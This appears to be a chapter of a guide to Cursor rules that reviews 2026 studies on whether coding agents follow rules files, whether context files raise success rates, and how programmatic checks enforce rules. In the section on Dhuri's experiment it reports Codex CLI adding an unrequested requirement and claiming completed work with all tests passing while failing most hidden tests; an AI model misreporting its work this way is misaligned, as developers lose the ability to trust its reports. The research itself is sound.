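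One team at Cursor had a large and fast-growing collection of lessons from its own work. To make sure past decisions held as the code changed, the team spent about a day building kb-reviewer, an agent that compares every pull request in the team's main codebase with the collection. *Introducing the Agent SDK* (Lalkaka, 20 October 2026) presents kb-reviewer as an example of what customers could build with Cursor's new toolkit for custom agents.

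Unlike a memory or a rule, this reviewer checks code after it is written, so it can catch violations by both people and agents, even if the relevant lesson wasn't in the context at the time. It also depends on a model, and can miss a contradiction or report one that isn't there, but it cites the note behind each finding so the engineer can check it.

It also encourages engineers to reconcile the discrepancies it reports. Sometimes they will need to change the code, and sometimes the lesson, because a decision from last year may no longer suit the project. Lalkaka gives no figures for how often the reviewer's findings are correct or how often engineers act on them.

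## Tests of whether agents follow rules and gain from them, 2026

When developers complain that a rule doesn't work, the rule may never have reached the model, the agent may have received it but not followed it, or the agent may have followed it without improving the work. The 2026 experiments mostly test whether agents comply and whether compliance helps, because the researchers made sure that the instructions were in the context.

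For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) had to add an import line to CLAUDE.md because Claude Code doesn't load AGENTS.md by default. For *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) saved one rules file under four names so that each of four agents would read it. A developer who switches agents without such a step may think the new agent is ignoring the rules when it never loaded the file.

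The main experiments tested Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, so applying their results to Cursor is an inference. Results about how models respond to written instructions are more likely to apply to Cursor than results about behavior that depends on the harness, such as loading rules by glob. Most of the experiments used a file that was always in the context, so they are closest to testing a Cursor rule set to Always Apply.

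### How often agents follow a rule

McMillan instructed Claude Code to start the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Code added the comment to 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons, which used the model Sonnet 4.6.

Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect. Neither did moving the instruction within the file, or adding a second file that forbade comments inside functions. Keeping rules under 500 lines, as Anysphere advises, may still save room in the context, but there was no sign in this experiment that a longer file within that limit makes an agent less likely to follow one simple instruction. The experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points.

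The task affected compliance much more. Claude Code complied in 84.4% of functions when it built a button component and 71.3% when it built an analytics page, but only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar.

Compliance also fell during a session. McMillan found that each further function lowered the odds of the comment by about 5.6% on average. At a constant rate, an agent that complied two times in three at the start would comply about 53% of the time ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven. In component files for the analytics page, compliance dropped from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward, while a task to add a login system showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data and calls for independent replication. Dhuri predicted before testing that the effect of rules would fade over a three-step task,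 but the result was inconclusive.

Before version 0.49, a Cursor rule that had dropped out of a long conversation would have looked much the same to the user.

An agent can also comply with a rule by coincidence, because it would have done the same thing without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by identifying rules that oppose a model's usual behaviour, partly by running tasks with the rules withheld. They then gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules overall, but 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed their usual behaviour, and every model did worse on such rules. A language model helped decide most of the verdicts, so small differences between models mean little.

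Many rule files are full of general guidelines that an agent may not need. An agent that writes tidy code when a rule tells it to might have done so without the rule. Developers can roughly test whether a rule is needed by removing it, repeating a few tasks and seeing whether anything changes.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which instructions in different places contradicted each other. Agents tended to follow instructions in system prompts, project files and user requests over those in tool and skill descriptions. If Cursor behaves similarly, its agent is more likely to obey a prohibition in a project rule than one in a skill description.

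### Twenty rules at once

An agent can follow each rule in most runs and still follow all of them in only a few. Suppose a project has 20 rules and the agent follows each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would then follow all 20 in about 36% of runs (0.95^20). At 80% per rule, which is near the middle of the range in Harness-IF, it would follow all 20 in about 1% of runs.

Failures to follow different rules may not be independent. An agent that loses track of its instructions late in a session may break several rules at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none. Conflicting rules reduce the share of fully compliant runs, because obeying one means breaking another. If an agent follows each of 20 rules in 95% of runs, the share of runs that follow all 20 could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The 36% figure, which assumes independence,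 only illustrates that a developer who checks the whole result will see more failures than the rate for a single rule suggests.

### Whether context files raise the success rate

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether context files help agents complete their tasks. They built 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written context files, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark of real GitHub issues from repositories without such files. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

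Each agent attempted the tasks both with no context file and with one that a model had generated using the agent's recommended command. It also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own context file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

| Context file, compared with none | Tasks | Average change in success rate | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
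| Machine-written | 300 from SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Machine-written | 138 new | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developer-written | 138 new | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. A p-value of 0.21 means that, if the files made no difference, about a fifth of such experiments would show a gap at least this large. Developer-written files did significantly better than machine-written ones (p = 0.038), which is a reason to read a generation command's output before committing it.

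Some later papers cite a more negative result from an earlier version. McMillan, for example, reported in May that context files tended to reduce task success. The revised version supports only the weaker conclusion that the files didn't reliably change task success.

Agents followed the instructions in their context files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of improvement. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents with context files also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which accounts for much of the added cost.

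The repository overviews were disappointing. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it reached a file that the real fix had changed, and context files did not meaningfully reduce the number. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, because it searched for the context files and reread them even though their text was already in its context. Jiang and Nam had asked whether writing down project information helps more than letting the agent search for it. For descriptions of the folder structure, it apparently doesn't, at least in these Python projects.

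Passing tests is a narrow measure of a rule's benefit. A rule to keep a component's styles in a CSS module may do what the team wants without affecting whether the software works. Gloaguen and colleagues still consider context files useful for unusual coding practices.

A smaller experiment from July had similar results. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, from three Python repositories, for 288 evaluated runs. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole AGENTS.md in every prompt, or with a hint to consult a set of topic files when needed. The third setup resembles a Cursor rule that has only a description. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its runs with no context file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with the hint. Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, respectively.

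The study has too few tasks to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that the design would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. In the near misses Khatri examined, agents lacked skill at the task rather than a fact about the repository. In one failure, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure. No convention in the project's file would have corrected that choice.

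Adding more kinds of instruction doesn't reliably help. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) tested all 31 combinations of five categories of instruction, including an overview, descriptions of functions and testing instructions. Agents in OpenCode had to rebuild five small Python libraries using only the resulting instruction file. About 13% of the GPT-5.4 versions passed all the original tests, and none of the Gemma 4 versions did. The best results came from files with one to three categories. But the researchers ran each combination only once per library and model, and rebuilding a library from a description is unlike most work in Cursor, where the agent can read the existing code.

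### Shorter runs, but not always

Context files may save time even if they don't raise the success rate. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, a drop of 28.6%, and the median number of output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) fell by 16.6%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

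This seems to contradict the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since Lulla and colleagues limited theirs to 100 changed lines in at most five files. They also selected AGENTS.md files that covered conventions, project structure and a project description. They suggest that such files spare the agent some exploration, but Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that effect and didn't find it. In Khatri's experiment, Codex's run time barely changed.

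Khatri found one saving with a plausible cause. The context file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the whole file, and 1.67 times with files it could consult on demand. Its runs were about 24% shorter with either the whole file or the on-demand files. The comparison covers only five tasks, but a warning like this is useful to write down because an agent would otherwise have to run the suite to learn how long it takes.

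### When obeying a rule lowered the score

Dhuri published an experiment in November that shows how following rules can do harm. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked on small web applications that Dhuri had built, with tests hidden from the agents. Each application had a three-step task. The agents worked with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of the same length.

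Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file and 67.7% with the rules. It passed 100% with the neutral file, so the rules' content caused the drop, not the extra text. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Two of the rules clashed on these tasks, though Dhuri hadn't intended them to. One required idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request so that, for example, it doesn't charge a customer twice. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for these keys. Codex CLI made the keys a requirement anyway, while the other agents kept to the task. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them for the requirement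 it had added.

This does not show a general weakness in Codex, because each combination was run only once, the 11 steps came from only four applications, and the hidden tests followed Dhuri's own view of which rule should take precedence, which the file never specified. Another developer might have wanted idempotency keys in a payment system. A developer could avoid the conflict by narrowing the rule, for instance to "add idempotency keys when the task calls for them".

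### Rules that the code already breaks

A rule can also conflict with the project itself. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. They estimate that 2.2% of 41,090 references to files and folders were wrong. They report that an earlier study by Treude and Baltes found outdated references to parts of the code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. The figures are compatible because the earlier study counted every repository with at least one outdated reference.

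Rules about which parts of the code may import others were much less accurate. Of 184 that a program could check, 33 (18%) were already broken the day they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One file prohibited importing a user-interface library that the team was removing, but the project still imported it in 132 places. An agent working there receives a prohibition along with many examples of the forbidden practice, though Ghimire and Damian didn't test how agents respond. They suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A rule such as "Don't add new imports of this library; existing ones will go during the migration" would explain the mismatch.

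Maintaining rules may be worthwhile. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 160 rule updates and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterward, according to Ghimire and Damian. Developers may have corrected some of that code themselves, so the agent wasn't necessarily responsible for the improvement.

Newer models can also make older instructions unnecessary. In September 2026, Anysphere reported that newer models had let it cut about 66% of Cursor's own system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model. Developers who added rules to correct an older model's habits have reason to try removing them too. The cut is weaker evidence for removing rules that record facts about a project.

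### Replacing advice with checks

Programs can enforce some rules, so that compliance doesn't depend on the model's attention. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to turn the instructions in AGENTS.md files into small programs. Some intercept forbidden commands before they run, while others look for banned patterns in the code or trace which parts import which. When a check fails, the agent receives an error naming the rule and can try again.

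Sharma tested this on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, using OpenCode with GPT-5.2. With the instructions only in the prompt, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations, and the agent solved 53.0% of the tasks. With the checks and up to five rounds of correction, 88.3% of the patches had no violations, and the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks.

The compliance figures are biased in favor of the checks, because the same checks guided the agent and counted the violations. Human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of a sample of violations that the checks had flagged in existing code, so about one in six was a false alarm. Sharma also tried feedback from a second language model that reviewed each patch against AGENTS.md, and found that each kind of feedback mainly improved results on its own measure. The checks found no violations in only 50.3% of the patches revised with the model's feedback, a lower share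 than with no feedback. When the reviewing model judged the patches instead, it rated those revised with its own feedback best and those corrected using the checks no better than the originals.

If a rule is vague, a strict check based on it can also block things the developer meant to allow. Given the rule "Use pnpm", ContextCov blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule to cover only one folder. For rules that require judgement about design, it only gives a warning, because a language model has to assess them. Developers could write similar checks as hooks in Cursor, but these would have the same limits.

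Sharma built ContextCov to stop mistakes by a non-malicious agent, not to keep out an attacker. Anysphere likewise warns against relying on rules as the only security control. In Dhuri's tests, agents seldom attempted forbidden actions, and a gate in front of the service blocked the attempts they did make, with or without the rules file.
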